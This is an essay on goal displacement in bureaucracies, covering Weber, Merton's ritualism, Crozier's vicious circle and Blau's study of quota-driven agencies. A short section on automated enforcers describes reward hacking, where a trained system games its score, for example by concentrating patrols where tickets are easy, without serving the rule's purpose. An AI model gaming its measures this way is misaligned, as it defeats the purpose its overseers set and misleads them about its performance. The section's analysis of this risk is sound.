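# Goal displacement in bureaucracies and automated rule enforcement

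## Rules, purposes and the officials or machines that apply them

Goal displacement is the shift of an organization's working aim from its purpose to something meant to serve that purpose. It occurs when judges in a criminal court come to care mainly about clearing the docket, or when a police department comes to pursue ticket counts instead of safe streets. Sociologists described the process in political parties and government offices in the first half of the twentieth century. It has become relevant again because agencies now use software for part of their enforcement work, and it is not obvious whether a machine would be more or less prone to displacement than an official.

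### Why organizations govern by rules

The usual starting point is the German sociologist Max Weber (1864–1920), whose chapter on bureaucracy appears in English in the reader *The Anthropology of the State*. Weber argued that for most of history, rulers governed through "personal trustees, companions, or court-servants" rather than permanent offices (reprinted in Hurst 2019, *Classical Sociological Theory and Foundations of American Sociology*). These agents got their commissions case by case, their powers were not precisely defined, and what a subject received depended a good deal on favor.

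A modern bureaucracy replaces these people with offices. Each office has fixed duties and limited powers, and sits in a hierarchy, so a citizen who dislikes a decision can appeal to the level above. Officials work from written files. They have specialist training, earn a salary set by rank, usually hold their posts for life and expect promotion. They decide by general rules, which a person can learn, rather than by a separate command in each case.

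These features support one another, as Peter Blau explains in his part of a multi-author encyclopedia article (Blau, Perrow and colleagues, in *Organizations*). Dividing complicated work among specialists creates a coordination problem, which a hierarchy addresses. But superiors cannot check every decision, so rules govern the routine ones. Impersonal discipline might then alienate the staff, but secure careers keep them loyal.

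Weber expected bureaucracy to be reliable. He compared its advantages over other forms of administration to those of a machine over handwork, because it was faster, more precise and more continuous. Firms could calculate in advance what the authorities would do, which he thought capitalist business demanded. He also expected officials to treat people equally, deciding "without regard for persons", so that a minister's nephew and a stranger would get the same answer.

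He thought these gains had drawbacks. People without property, he noted, get little from formal equality, since they want an administration that improves their chances in life. He also conceded, in a parenthesis, that bureaucracy creates obstacles to handling a case in the way that suits it best. He did not pursue the point there because he thought it belonged elsewhere, but later sociologists took it up.

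All of this describes an ideal type, a deliberately purified picture. *Weberian Bureaucracy* (2021), in the Oxford Research Encyclopedia of Politics, attributes the habit of calling any traditional bureaucracy "Weberian" to Weber's readers rather than to Weber. Blau finds it unclear whether Weber meant to describe large organizations or to tell people how to build efficient ones.

For Weber, an official is loyal to the purpose of the office, not to a person or, strictly speaking, to the rules. He expected every official act to have a reason that could be debated, either that a norm covers the case or that the act is a sensible means to an end. The two kinds of reason usually support the same act, and problems arise when they don't.

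### What a rule and a target stand in for

Suppose a town wants children to cross the street outside a school unharmed. That desired result is the purpose. Police officers cannot enforce it directly, because they cannot ticket a driver for an accident that might have happened. So the town passes a rule, a general instruction about conduct, that bans driving above 20 miles per hour. The police chief cannot tell from her desk whether the street has become safer, so she sets a target of 100 speeding tickets a month.

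Slow driving and the ticket count both stand in for the children's safety, but slow driving is a means to it, while the ticket count is mostly a sign of it. The ticket count is a proxy, a measurable or checkable stand-in for a goal that cannot be observed directly. Compliance with the speed limit can become a proxy too, once somebody starts to count it. Public agencies routinely use proxies, and Bohte and Meier (2000), in *Goal displacement*, give the usual reason, which is that outputs such as inspections or solved cases are easier to measure than an agency's contribution to a protected environment or a workplace free of discrimination.

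Neither the rule nor the target matches the purpose perfectly. A driver who does 30 at three in the morning endangers no child despite breaking the rule, and one who keeps to 20 in thick fog as school lets out may well kill one. This is the gap between what a rule's words require (its letter) and what people made it to achieve (its purpose). The target matches the purpose even less closely. The political scientist Michael Lipsky (1980) observes in *Street-Level Bureaucracy* that police can meet a month's ticket quota in a single day, which leaves the rest of the month unguarded. He also notes that a rising arrest rate may mean better policing, more crime, or only that patrols have moved.

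A founding goal is a purpose set down when an institution or regime is created and meant to bind it afterwards, such as a clause in a charter establishing a traffic authority "to keep children safe on the way to school". Founding goals are often less firm than they look. Lipsky points to the Economic Opportunity Act of 1964, the American antipoverty law. Its framers could not agree on what it was for, so they left the disagreement to the administrators. Anyone who promises to enforce a founding goal therefore has to ask first whether the founders agreed on one.

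### Goal displacement and its neighbors

A dictionary entry, *goals-displacement*, credits the discovery of goal displacement to Robert Michels, who studied the German Social Democrats before the First World War. As Blau retells it, the party's leaders needed a strong organization to carry out a radical program. Protecting the organization then became so important to them that they replaced the radical program with a milder one.

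Goal displacement takes two main forms. In one, means-ends inversion, people come to value a means, such as a rule, as an end. Merton (1957), in *Social Theory and Social Structure*, traced this to the discipline that bureaucracies instill in their staff. The means need not be a written rule. Lipsky cites as a classic case Martin Levin's study of criminal court judges, who tended to treat getting through their caseload as an end in itself.

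The other form is proxy fixation, in which people pursue a proxy in place of the goal. Lipsky's housing inspectors could raise their apparent productivity by visiting more premises, but with lower standards and less time in each. People need not value the proxy for its own sake. An inspector may think the count is silly and still pursue it because a supervisor rewards it, whereas a judge subject to means-ends inversion believes that a cleared docket is a job well done. Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to lose its connection with a goal once it is used as a target, is closely related to proxy fixation. *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* (John, Caldwell and colleagues, 2024) groups Goodhart's law with goal displacement under the heading of proxy failure.

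Huizinga and de Bree (2025), in *Balancing Between Extremes*, describe growing evidence of several types of goal displacement in regulatory enforcement agencies, and attribute much of the displacement to a failure to account for how ambiguous the agencies' goals are. In *Indications of Goal Displacement in Regulatory Enforcement Agencies*, enforcement professionals from a range of fields named the types they thought did the most damage, including a narrowing of goals after a disaster and a diversion of effort under strict output-based management. These insider reports are good evidence that staff recognize the pattern, but much weaker evidence of how often it occurs.

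Goal displacement differs from corruption. An officer who takes twenty dollars to tear up a ticket knows that he is betraying both the rule and its purpose. If he instead writes all hundred tickets on a downhill stretch where no child ever walks, he betrays only the purpose and may have an excellent record. The distinction is not perfectly sharp, because the new goals often suit the staff. The dictionary definition includes this point, and Michels's party leaders, for example, had positions to lose.

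Not every failure to reach a goal is goal displacement, either. An officer with a badly calibrated radar gun is still trying to protect the children. Charles Perrow, who wrote the part of *Organizations* on goals, argued that many of the cases in the literature do not concern goals at all. In those cases, the means were inefficient or too inflexible for a new situation, or the researcher had applied an unrealistic standard. He has a point, since an outdated rule and a rule followed for its own sake lead to the same bad decision. The difference probably shows only when someone demonstrates that the rule is failing, because officials who still care about its purpose will want to change it, while those who have lost sight of that purpose will defend it.

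Sociologists call an open change of goal "succession of goals", and that term fits the March of Dimes better than "displacement" does. This American charity began in 1938 as a campaign against polio and turned to birth defects after a vaccine had brought the disease under control. Everyday Sociology Blog's *Goal Displacement* (2016) gives it as the classic example of displacement, but its leaders announced the change, and birth defects are a purpose in their own right, not a means to fighting polio. A skeptic could answer that the real aim had become keeping the charity alive, which would make the case fit Michels's account. In such disputes, it helps to compare what an organization announces with what its policies pursue. Perrow describes a hospital whose official goals changed only gradually while its effective policies swung sharply from serving poor Jewish patients toward serving middle-class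 patients of any faith. Such a gap between official goals and policy needs explaining in a way that an announced change does not.

### Discretion

Officials who apply rules often also decide what the rules amount to in practice. Discretion is an enforcer's freedom to depart from a rule's wording, or to decide a case the wording doesn't cover. Lipsky called public workers who deal directly with citizens and have a lot of this freedom "street-level bureaucrats". They include teachers, police officers, social workers and lower-court judges. He argued that these workers make policy. Legislators and senior administrators set the main lines, but citizens get the sum of many small decisions made in crowded offices and patrol cars.

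Lipsky found that more rules do not always leave officials with less discretion. The law specifies so many offenses that police could not arrest everyone they see committing one, so they choose whom to arrest. Welfare regulations were so long and changed so often that caseworkers could follow little beyond the basic eligibility tests. He thought that discretion would survive attempts to abolish it, partly because many situations are too complicated for a set of instructions, and partly because the public wants compassion as well as impartiality. A judge, for example, should be able to notice that one defendant is unlike the last. Discretion also helps workers keep their self-respect and encourages clients to believe that workers can help them.

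Discretion can protect a purpose or defeat it, and Lipsky gives an example of each. In one, U.S. Veterans Administration hospitals could not treat outpatients, partly because Congress did not want them to compete with private doctors. An exception covered tests and treatment ahead of an expected admission. Doctors seem to have used it to treat veterans who needed care but whom they had no plan to admit. Lipsky infers this from what happened when the agency allowed outpatient care. At one hospital, the new program took in 148 patients in five months, while the pre-admission list fell from 122 to 73, and 51 people moved directly from that list to the program.

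In Boston, by contrast, housing employees bent a rule in ways that undermined its purpose. Under federal pressure to racially integrate public housing, the city's housing authority adopted a rule in 1968 that applicants would receive offers only in the three projects with the highest vacancy rates. Many employees disliked the rule and worried most about the elderly poor whites they had traditionally favored. They told favored applicants how to qualify as emergencies, files went missing, and project managers did not report vacancies. The integration plan failed, in large part because of this discretion.

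A strict enforcer would have turned the veterans away, but would also have given the other applicants in Boston a fairer chance. Anyone arguing for or against discretion in general has to account for both outcomes. Perrow warned that many organizations would fall into disorder if employees dropped the rules and followed their own partial view of the goals. Lipsky sympathized with street-level workers, but thought that heavy caseloads regularly pushed them into goal displacement of their own, as processing people quickly replaced caring for them as individuals.

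### Three kinds of automated enforcer

Lawmakers who distrust discretion usually tighten the rule, and the discretion moves elsewhere. New York under Governor Nelson Rockefeller imposed severe mandatory sentences on drug dealers, including a minimum of life imprisonment for addicts on methadone who occasionally sold a dose. Lipsky recounts that the district attorney, Richard Kuh, began charging these addicts with lesser crimes whose penalties he thought proportionate. Software can remove this discretion, though how it does so varies between systems.

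A rules engine applies conditions written in advance and makes no judgment of its own. One of the simplest examples is a camera that issues a fine to every car above 20 miles per hour. Weber already knew the idea from a caricature of the modern judge as an automaton that takes in documents and fees at the top and drops out a verdict with reasons at the bottom. Jurists angrily rejected the image, and Weber suspected they did so because a consistently bureaucratic justice would come rather close to it. A program that decides welfare claims replaces far more judgment than a speed camera does, since traffic duty is one of the few police jobs in which Lipsky saw little discretion.

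Other systems, called trained enforcers here, learn how to enforce rules from examples or feedback. Developers can train one to maximize a score, such as the number of speeding tickets that survive an appeal. Nobody writes out the conditions it applies. Training strengthens whatever behavior raises the score, so if sending every patrol to the downhill stretch raises it, the system will send them there. AI researchers call it reward hacking when a system scores well on its training or test measure without doing the intended task.

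Developers can also build a trained enforcer meant to understand and apply a rule's purpose. This would probably be a large language model, a program trained on large amounts of text. It would receive the rule, the reasons for it and the facts of the case, and would have to decide as a sensible official would, letting off the driver at three in the morning and stopping the one in the fog. The line between this system and the score-maximizer is blurry, because developers commonly train language models by rewarding answers that some judge approves, and approval is also a proxy.

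A rules engine has no pension to protect and no pride in knowing the rulebook, so it cannot come to value a rule for its own sake as an official can. But it will fine the driver at three in the morning every time, because no officer is there to wave the car on. In Boston, it would have kept to the list, at least until the project managers stopped reporting vacancies. A machine built to maximize a score would keep pursuing the quota, which could help or do harm. A machine that understood a rule's purpose might do openly what the veterans' doctors did through a fiction, but it might also settle, in thousands of cases at once, a dispute that the founders had left open. Would handing enforcement to each of these machines lessen goal displacement or make it worse?

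## Ritualism: when keeping the rule becomes the aim

In 1940 the American sociologist Robert Merton published "Bureaucratic Structure and Personality", still the best-known account of officials who follow a rule for its own sake. Merton thought Weber had looked almost exclusively at what bureaucracy achieves. Merton examined the drawbacks of the same features, and argued that the discipline that makes officials dependable also leaves some of them unable to help the people they serve. The result is ritualism, in which people follow procedure strictly but have lost sight of its purpose.

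### Merton's argument in four steps

Merton starts from the premise that a bureaucracy works only if its officials respond predictably and take the regulations seriously. This devotion to the rules leads officials to treat them as absolute, as simply right rather than useful for some purpose. When a case arises that the drafters did not clearly foresee, officials cannot adapt the rule to it. Merton concludes that the same things that make a bureaucracy efficient in general make it inefficient in particular instances.

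Merton does not claim that bureaucracies are inefficient overall. If an office handles a thousand ordinary applications for every odd one, strictness may well be worth the harm it does in the odd case. He does not estimate how common odd cases are, so readers cannot use the essay to judge when that harm outweighs the benefits.

Merton's argument depends mostly on the claim that devotion turns rules into absolutes. He uses the idea of a "margin of safety" to explain why people who need discipline for their work end up valuing the rule itself. An engineer makes the supports of a bridge stronger than the expected load requires. Similarly, Merton argues, organizations make sure that officials will conform by instilling a stronger sense of duty, and of the limits of one's authority, than the work technically needs. The excess feeling then moves from the organization's aims to the details of behavior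 that the rules require. The analogy is good, but an engineer calculates the margin, and Merton does not explain how anyone could measure the excess feeling in a tax office.

Merton also borrowed the economist Thorstein Veblen's term "trained incapacity" for skills that become blind spots when conditions change. He illustrated it with an example from the critic Kenneth Burke, in which chickens that have learned to come for food when a bell rings also come when the farmer rings the same bell to gather them for slaughter.

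Merton treats trained incapacity and ritualism as parts of one process, but it helps to distinguish them. In his example of trained incapacity, chickens that have learned to come to a bell for food also come when it is rung to gather them for slaughter. They still want food and have misread the situation. A ritualist may see clearly that an applicant deserves help, but feel that the rule matters more.

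### What keeps the attachment strong

Merton traced officials' attachment to rules to ordinary features of office life. Pensions, scheduled raises and promotion by seniority reward people for conforming over a whole career, and he thought officials adapt their thoughts and feelings to that prospect and become timid. Seniority also gives colleagues little reason to compete, so they develop a sense of common destiny. They may defend their shared position against the public, or against the elected politician who is nominally in charge. If officials feel slighted by a new chief, they can withhold information until he makes mistakes, or send him more documents than he can read or even sign.

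Merton warned against attributing all of this to self-interest. Officials are also proud of their craft and dislike outsiders changing their routines. He found the same pride among pickpockets, who delight in mastering the difficult theft from a left front trouser pocket despite the risk. In an office, pride can lead to what Merton called sanctification, in which a procedure introduced for technical reasons acquires moral standing and departing from it feels wrong.

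Sorting people into categories adds to the problem by hiding much of the evidence that a rule has misfired, rather than by making anyone fond of the rule. General rules require an official to assign each person to a class and treat him accordingly, so the official overlooks the peculiarities of his case. The applicant, who is sure that his case is special, finds the official haughty. Unemployed men collecting insurance payments at the Greenwich Employment Exchange made this complaint about the clerks, but they could not go elsewhere as a shop's dissatisfied customers can.

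Some of this feeling for rules is useful. When an official does a favor for a friend, colleagues get angry and talk of nepotism or graft. Merton regarded this anger as spontaneous, but it protects the impersonal treatment that bureaucracies exist to provide. An office whose staff had no feeling for rules would lose this protection, and its staff might act like the Boston housing employees who helped favored applicants get around the integration rule.

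### Bernt Balchen's citizenship

Merton's main example of ritualism is the case of Bernt Balchen, the Norwegian pilot who flew the explorer Richard Byrd over the South Pole in 1929. Balchen declared in 1927 that he intended to become an American citizen. In June 1931 the Department of Labor ruled that he could not have his citizenship papers because, having been in Antarctica with Byrd, he had not lived in the United States for five continuous years.

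The newspaper report that Merton quotes is plainly sympathetic to Balchen. Balchen had sailed on a ship under the American flag, as an invaluable member of an American expedition, to a base called Little America in territory to which there was an American claim. The naturalization bureau replied that it could not assume Little America was American soil, because that would mean ruling on international questions outside its authority.

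Merton's account ends there, but Balchen became a citizen soon afterward, on November 5, 1931, before a judge in Hackensack, New Jersey. *A Tribute to Bernt Balchen*, by the Minnesota congressman Martin Sabo (1999), credits a special act of Congress passed in 1931 with overriding the department. SNAC's archival biography, *Balchen, Bernt, 1899-1973*, also mentions a special act but dates it to 1930.

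Neither version fits the dates. An act passed in 1930 would have left the department with nothing to refuse the following June. Congress could not have stepped in between the refusal and November either, because the new Congress did not meet until December 7, 1931, according to the U.S. Congress's *Private Laws of the Seventy-Second Congress of the United States of America* (1932).

So a judge is the more likely answer. Courts granted citizenship and could do so over the government's objection. In Counsel Stack's *In re Ringstad* (1930), a court granted citizenship to a man who had been in South America for his employer, because he had kept his residence in Pittsburgh. It is not known whether the judge in Hackensack reasoned the same way.

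Balchen's case is weaker evidence of ritualism than its place in the essay suggests. Congress had amended the law in 1929 so that an absence of a year or more during the required period "shall break the continuity" of residence, and Byrd's expedition had kept Balchen away for longer than that. The court in *In re Roerich* (Cetient) thought nobody could misunderstand the new wording. Even officials with no fondness for the rule would have had trouble getting around it. The bureau also had a point about Little America, since naturalization clerks should probably not rule on territorial claims in Antarctica.

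The Balchen case illustrates a rule that failed because its drafters had not considered polar pilots. It does not show that officials had come to revere the rule, since Merton gives no evidence of how they felt about it. In 1936 Congress partly fixed the problem by amending the law so that certain kinds of employment abroad, if proven, no longer interrupted an applicant's residence (U.S. Congress, 1936). This is roughly how Weber's hierarchy should work, with exceptions made by people who have the authority to make them.

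### The ritualist who gives up

Two years before his essay on bureaucracy, Merton (1938) described a rather different ritualist in *Social Structure and Anomie*, which examines why some people break society's norms. A society sets goals, such as wealth, and approves certain means of reaching them. Most people accept both, which Merton calls conformity. Innovators keep the goal but drop the approved means, as swindlers do. Ritualists drop the goal but keep the means. Retreatists, such as vagrants, drop both, and rebels try to replace both.

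On this account, people become ritualists through frustration. They have absorbed the rules too thoroughly to cheat, but they cannot succeed honestly, so they give up the goal and keep following the rules. For example, a clerk might stop hoping to get rich but still arrive at nine every morning.

This clerk gives up on his own success, whereas the official in Merton's 1940 essay loses sight of his organization's purpose and may be doing very well in his career. Merton still saw a connection, and cited the bureaucrat as an example of what happens in groups where means have become ends. Frustration could plausibly produce ritualism in an office too. A caseworker who finds that she cannot lift anyone out of poverty may settle for complete files, much as Lipsky's overloaded workers settled for processing people quickly.

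Ritualists often maintain that their procedures still serve the original purpose. Merton suggested in a footnote to his 1938 essay that ritualism has gone furthest where nobody feels the need to say so. If he is right, there is more hope for an office that gives a bad reason for requiring a form than for one that gives no reason, because a critic can test the bad reason.

### Rules as weapons and shields

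Merton explained rigidity mainly by what officials feel. The later sociologists Alvin Gouldner and Michel Crozier paid more attention to what people stand to gain from rules.

Gouldner studied an American gypsum plant where a new manager had replaced an easygoing regime with closer supervision and formal discipline. Talking About Organizations' *Patterns of Bureaucracy* summarizes the three patterns of rules he distinguished by who accepted them. In a mock bureaucracy, neither managers nor workers take the rules seriously, usually because someone higher up imposed them. In a representative bureaucracy, both sides find the rules meaningful and expect each other to keep them. In a punishment-centered bureaucracy, one side forces rules on the other. That side is usually management, though it can be workers.

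These patterns are a problem for Merton. If training in discipline were enough to make people revere rules, the same plant would probably not have had rules that everyone ignored. Gouldner also found that supervisors and workers both used punitive rules to bargain, because either side could insist on a rule or let it drop. For instance, a foreman might overlook lateness in exchange for effort, then enforce the rule again when the effort stopped.

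Crozier, a French sociologist who studied two state organizations he called the Clerical Agency and the Industrial Monopoly, thought this was Gouldner's most important finding. *The Bureaucratic System of Organization* also describes a loop Gouldner had noticed. Impersonal rules ease the tension between bosses and subordinates because bosses give fewer personal orders. But the rules also reinforce the workers' low motivation, which is why workers need close supervision in the first place, so the tension and the demand for rules persist.

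Crozier then raised two questions about Merton's theory, which he admitted were naive questions. He asked why people stick to strict rules that work badly, and why an organization doesn't keep getting worse if each failure leads to more control. He answered that rules protect people from one another. At the Clerical Agency, everyone gave up initiative in return for independence. Regulations dictated even the order in which staff carried out each operation. Competitive examinations decided who moved up to another category, and seniority decided most things within a category. Because superiors could not reward or punish anyone, they had little power over their subordinates, and the subordinates had little to bargain with.

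Impersonal rules are one of four elements in what Crozier calls the "vicious circle" of bureaucracy. The second is centralization. To prevent favoritism, the organization gives decisions the rules leave open to people too remote to be pressured. These people don't know the problems first-hand, and the field staff who do cannot act. The third element is the isolation of the ranks from one another, which leaves each person answering mainly to their peers. The fourth is informal power, which grows around whatever the rules have failed to make predictable.

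When a rule fails in such an organization, pressure builds for a more detailed and binding one, and the cycle repeats. Crozier defined a bureaucratic organization as one that cannot learn from its errors. The 1936 change to American naturalization law only partly fits this pattern, because Congress made the rule more detailed in order to loosen it.

In Crozier's account, ritualism is largely a group strategy. Employees whose prospects depend on their group's standing benefit from insisting that the group's own small task is an end in itself, and from punishing colleagues who admit otherwise. At the Industrial Monopoly, Crozier found that people's private opinions sometimes differed from what they said in public. Ritualism would hurt employees whose prospects depended instead on joining other groups and showing that they understood larger goals. He noted that many large private organizations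 had many petty rules without much ritualism, which is hard to explain if strict rules alone produce it.

Crozier thought that even the old-fashioned clerk who followed his instructions to the letter did so for a reason, which was to protect himself from harsh treatment if he made a mistake. This explanation is close to Blau's claim that insecurity causes ritualism. French public employees also used exact obedience as a strike tactic. In a *grève du zèle*, or work-to-rule strike, they brought work to a stop by following every regulation exactly. The tactic depends on their knowing which rules they normally have to bend, so exact obedience doesn't prove that someone has forgotten what the rules are for.

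Crozier's theory has its own weaknesses. He built it from two organizations and acknowledged that the data were specifically French. It can also explain too much, because almost any behavior could be called a strategy, whether the official enforces a rule or waives it. And officials can use a rule strategically while sincerely believing in it. Recruits who begin by pretending that the procedure is sacred may well believe it after twenty years.

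### Are officials really attached to rules?

Merton's essay contains no systematic data. The examples of the chickens, the pickpockets and Balchen illustrate the theory but do not test it. Crozier wrote that empirical studies by several American sociologists, including Gouldner and Blau, had confirmed Merton's views. But the work he discusses mostly shows that bureaucratic controls have unwanted effects, which Crozier's own theory also predicts.

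"Bureaucratic Man" (1971), by the American sociologist Melvin Kohn, tested the claim that bureaucracy makes people rigid, using interviews with about 3,100 men in civilian jobs. Men in bureaucratic organizations were slightly more intellectually flexible, more open to new experience and more inclined to value self-direction than the others. Education explained part of the difference, but Kohn attributed more of it to working conditions, including the greater job protection that bureaucracies offer. Merton, by contrast, had counted secure careers among the causes of timidity.

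Research on red tape, meaning rules that impose a burden without serving their purpose, also gives little support to the stereotype that civil servants are unusually fond of rules. In a survey of managers, published in 1998 as "Organizational Rules and the 'Bureaucratic Personality'", Barry Bozeman and Hal Rainey found that those in private organizations were more likely than those in government to want more rules.

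Neither study refutes Merton. Kohn measured men's general outlook, but Merton said in 1938 that his categories described how people behave in particular roles, not their whole personalities, so a man who is open-minded at home may still be rigid at work. Bozeman and Rainey surveyed managers, not the clerks who turn applicants away, and a person can complain that there are too many rules while refusing to bend his own.

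A better test would follow officials through cases in which a rule plainly defeats its purpose and they could bend it at no risk to themselves. Merton's theory predicts that many would still refuse, while Crozier's predicts that most would bend the rule unless refusing benefited them or their group. Until someone runs such a test, it seems reasonable to believe that some officials revere rules, but not that reverence is the usual cause of rigid decisions. Crozier's theory better explains why organizations with equally strict rules differ so much in how ritualistic they are.

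### Which steps need a human mind

The demand for reliability comes from an organization's needs and doesn't depend on its officials' psychology. But for rules to become absolutes, officials must have feelings that can shift from a purpose to a procedure. Nearly everything Merton thought sustains those feelings, from pensions to pride, presupposes a person with a career and colleagues.

A rule fails in unforeseen cases because of what its drafters left out, whether or not officials treat compliance as an end in itself. Anyone who applies it strictly, whether out of reverence, fear or legal duty, will repeat the failure. The Department of Labor would have turned Balchen down in June 1931 even if every official there had thought the residence rule absurd, so long as they felt bound by the statute. Merton's conclusion that efficient arrangements produce inefficiency in particular instances also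 requires only an imperfect rule and strict application.

The psychology matters most after the failure. Merton thought that people who have come to attach symbolic meaning to the rules seldom fully realize that the rules are inadequate, so they are unlikely to ask for better ones. The officials Crozier described may understand the problem very well but have interests to protect.

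## Fixation on what is counted: Blau's two agencies

Officials can lose sight of a purpose even when they don't revere rules. In the late 1940s Peter Blau watched the staff of two American government agencies pursue whatever their superiors counted, sometimes at the expense of the people the agencies were meant to serve. His book about them, *The Dynamics of Bureaucracy* (1955), is an early and detailed account of proxy fixation. It also reports benefits of counting that later accounts often leave out.

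### Three months in each office

Blau wanted to check Weber's picture of bureaucracy against systematic data. He thought Weber had described the features of a typical bureaucracy and their effects at the same time, although only research can establish the effects (Swedberg, 2023, *Two Ways of Looking at Theory, Exemplified by The Dynamics of Bureaucracy*). He chose a state agency that helped unemployed people find jobs and a federal agency that checked whether employers obeyed a recent labor law. About 20 people worked in each. In 1948 and 1949 he spent three months in each office, observing how people worked and counting their dealings with one another where he could. A survey would not have told him enough about what went on inside a work group.

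Blau knew that two small offices cannot show how common anything is in government. In *Formal Organization*, Blau (1957) described the problem as a dilemma. Treating each employee as a separate case gives a researcher plenty of data but leaves out the organization, while studying the organization as a whole gives only one case, no matter how many people work there. Blau's partial solution was to compare groups within one organization, since they share most of their rules and differ in only some respects.

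Blau also admitted that, like most researchers, he had collected his data at one time and had to infer earlier changes from written records and other evidence. This matters especially for the employment office, because his account of it covers a series of changes and he was there for only part of that period.

### From counting interviews to counting placements

At first, the employment office judged its interviewers by how many interviews they held. The interviewers worked fast and found jobs for very few people, according to accounting professor James R. Martin's summary of a 1956 article on performance measures by V. F. Ridgway. Looking for a suitable vacancy takes time, and an interview counted the same whether or not the client left with a job to apply for.

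The office then adopted more statistics and published how many referrals each interviewer had made (clients sent to an employer with a vacancy). Interviewers now had a reason to concentrate on placements, the referrals that ended in a job. The new figures were much closer to the agency's purpose than the interview count had been, and productivity rose.

The staff adapted again. Interviewers could see one another's figures, so they began to compete, and some kept news of vacancies from their colleagues. They also neglected clients who were especially hard to place, since an hour spent on one of them could have produced several easier placements. The administration responded by giving the hard cases to a special unit, which Swedberg says partly made up for the neglect.

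Blau concluded from this last step that the harmful side effects of bureaucratic arrangements, which Merton had treated as disturbances, could also prompt an organization to change. This is a more hopeful view than Crozier's "vicious circle". Blau expected new solutions to keep causing new problems, but he thought people got better at dealing with the problems that recurred.

The evidence from the employment office partly supports him, since its second set of measures was better than its first and someone noticed the neglected clients. But three months is a short time to judge whether a repair has worked. The special unit presumably had to judge its own staff somehow, and if it counted placements, they would have been tempted to pick the easiest of the hard cases.

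### Why competition helped the interviewer and hurt the group

Interviewers judged by the same statistics were not all equally competitive. Blau compared two groups of them in a 1954 article, *Co-operation and competition in a bureaucracy*, and again in the book. Competitive interviewers produced more than their colleagues, but the more competitive group produced less than the other.

These findings are compatible, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose ten interviewers each hear of one vacancy a day. If an interviewer keeps her vacancy to herself, she has a 50 percent chance of filling it with one of her own clients. If she shares it, the chance that one of the ten fills it rises to 80 percent, but her own chance falls to 8 percent. When everyone shares, each interviewer makes an average of 0.8 placements a day. If only one hoards, she makes about 1.2, because she keeps her own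 vacancy and still has a chance at the other nine, while her colleagues fall to about 0.7. Every interviewer therefore has a reason to hoard, but if all ten do, each makes only 0.5 placements a day, fewer than if they had all shared.

A supervisor who looked only at individual records would therefore promote the hoarders and could make the office worse at finding people jobs. Counting placements person by person would then fail even by the agency's own measure, because the office as a whole would make fewer of them.

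Blau later worked out a way to test for such a group effect. He imagined fifty work groups of about ten people each, with a performance score for every member and a record of how often each one discussed problems with colleagues. In his hypothetical results, people who often discussed their problems scored 0.85 in groups where most members did the same, but 0.65 in groups where few did. People who rarely discussed their problems scored 0.70 in the first kind of group and 0.40 in the second. Each comparison is between people with the same habit, so the differences of 0.20 and 0.30 come from the group.

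In the employment office, Blau compared only two groups, and they differed in more than their competitiveness. He pointed to the security of their members' jobs, how heavily each supervisor relied on the records, and whether the interviewers had developed a shared professional outlook. All of these could have affected output directly. A group that is doing well may also find it easier to be generous. The comparison gives good reason to think that publishing individual figures can backfire, but it doesn't show by how much.

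### What the records improved

Blau found that the records also raised productivity, made interviewers more detached and impartial toward clients, and improved their relations with supervisors. He did not conclude that the agency should have stopped counting.

The second effect is surprising, since few people enjoy having their work measured. Blau compared the records to the conveyor belt in a car factory. The belt sets the pace, so the foreman does not have to keep telling people to hurry and can spend his time helping them. The records likewise put steady pressure on interviewers, so supervisors could leave them alone until they wanted advice. The more a supervisor relied on the figures to evaluate his staff, the larger the share of conversations his subordinates started. Even a talk about poor performance went better, because the supervisor could present it as help with improving the record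 rather than his personal opinion.

The records also left employees some freedom, since a supervisor who can see results doesn't need to dictate each step. An interviewer judged on placements could use whatever methods worked, while Merton's rule-bound official has to follow the procedure even when it achieves nothing.

The statistics led to impartiality less directly. Interviewers who wanted placements stopped considering anything about a client that didn't affect the chance of getting one. This led to quarrels with clients, which could have made interviewers angry or tempted them to give in. Instead, they complained and joked about clients with their colleagues, which relieved enough tension for them to stay detached. An interviewer with no friends in the office might have found it much harder to work under the same statistics.

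This impartiality had a limit. An official judged by placements gets no credit for favoring people he likes, as the housing employees in Boston did, but he has a reason to favor people employers already want. If employers are prejudiced against a group of applicants, an interviewer with no prejudice of his own may pass over its members to protect his figures.

### Eight cases a month

Investigators in the federal agency had a quota of eight cases a month. According to Martin's summary of Ridgway, they picked easy, fast cases toward the end of the month to meet the quota, and delayed or ignored some harder, more urgent ones.

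Each case counted as one, whether it concerned a clerical slip or an employer who had cheated dozens of workers. An investigator who had closed five cases by the last week needed three more to meet the quota, and he probably couldn't finish even one complicated inspection in that time. The harm came from which cases he chose to do first, even if every case was genuine and he investigated it honestly.

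This kind of displacement depends on workers being free to choose which work to do first. The agency could have reduced it by requiring investigators to take cases in the order they arrived, but then nobody could have moved an urgent case to the front. Weighting the cases by difficulty would preserve that freedom, but people would argue about the weights. Ridgway found the same behavior in factories, where managers with a monthly production quota filled the easy orders first, regardless of when customers had placed them.

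The investigators, who were not especially devoted to rules, consulted one another about difficult cases even though the agency forbade it and told them to take questions to their supervisor. According to Blau, they did not want to show their ignorance to the person who rated their work. But investigators whom everyone asked for advice rose in status, which threatened the unity of the group. Swedberg reports that those who sought advice compensated by being extra sociable, which made people more equal again.

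The investigators' way of meeting their quota hurt enforcement, but breaking the rule against consulting one another probably helped it more than obedience would have. Blau thought that talking through a problem could clarify an employee's thinking even if he received no useful advice. He thought colleagues gained too, because they might learn something for their own cases and were reassured to find that others also had difficulties.

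### Insecurity, rules and scores

Blau also disagreed with Merton about why some officials do cling to rules. He argued that ritualism comes less from the devotion to rules Merton described than from insecurity in an official's relations with superiors and colleagues. An official who fears criticism can always defend himself by showing that he followed the procedure.

Merton thought that safe, predictable careers encouraged officials to be timid. If Blau is right, protecting officials from arbitrary punishment should instead make them more willing to adapt a rule to its purpose. Kohn's later finding about job protection fits Blau better.

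It does not settle the matter, because insecurity and rigidity may have a common cause. An investigator who does not understand the law well has good reason both to feel insecure and to stick closely to the manual, and reassuring him would not teach him the law. To separate the effects of insecurity and incompetence, a researcher would need a case where officials became more secure but no more competent, for example by comparing otherwise similar staff before and after they gained permanent posts.

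Blau's account has the advantage of covering both kinds of displacement. An insecure official is likely to protect himself by satisfying whatever his superiors check, whether that means following procedure to the letter or pursuing good figures. Blau noted that judging people by results encourages them to take responsibility for complex tasks, but also creates anxiety that interferes with their decisions. Moving from rules to results therefore does not remove the official's insecurity, although it may lead him to respond to it in more useful ways.

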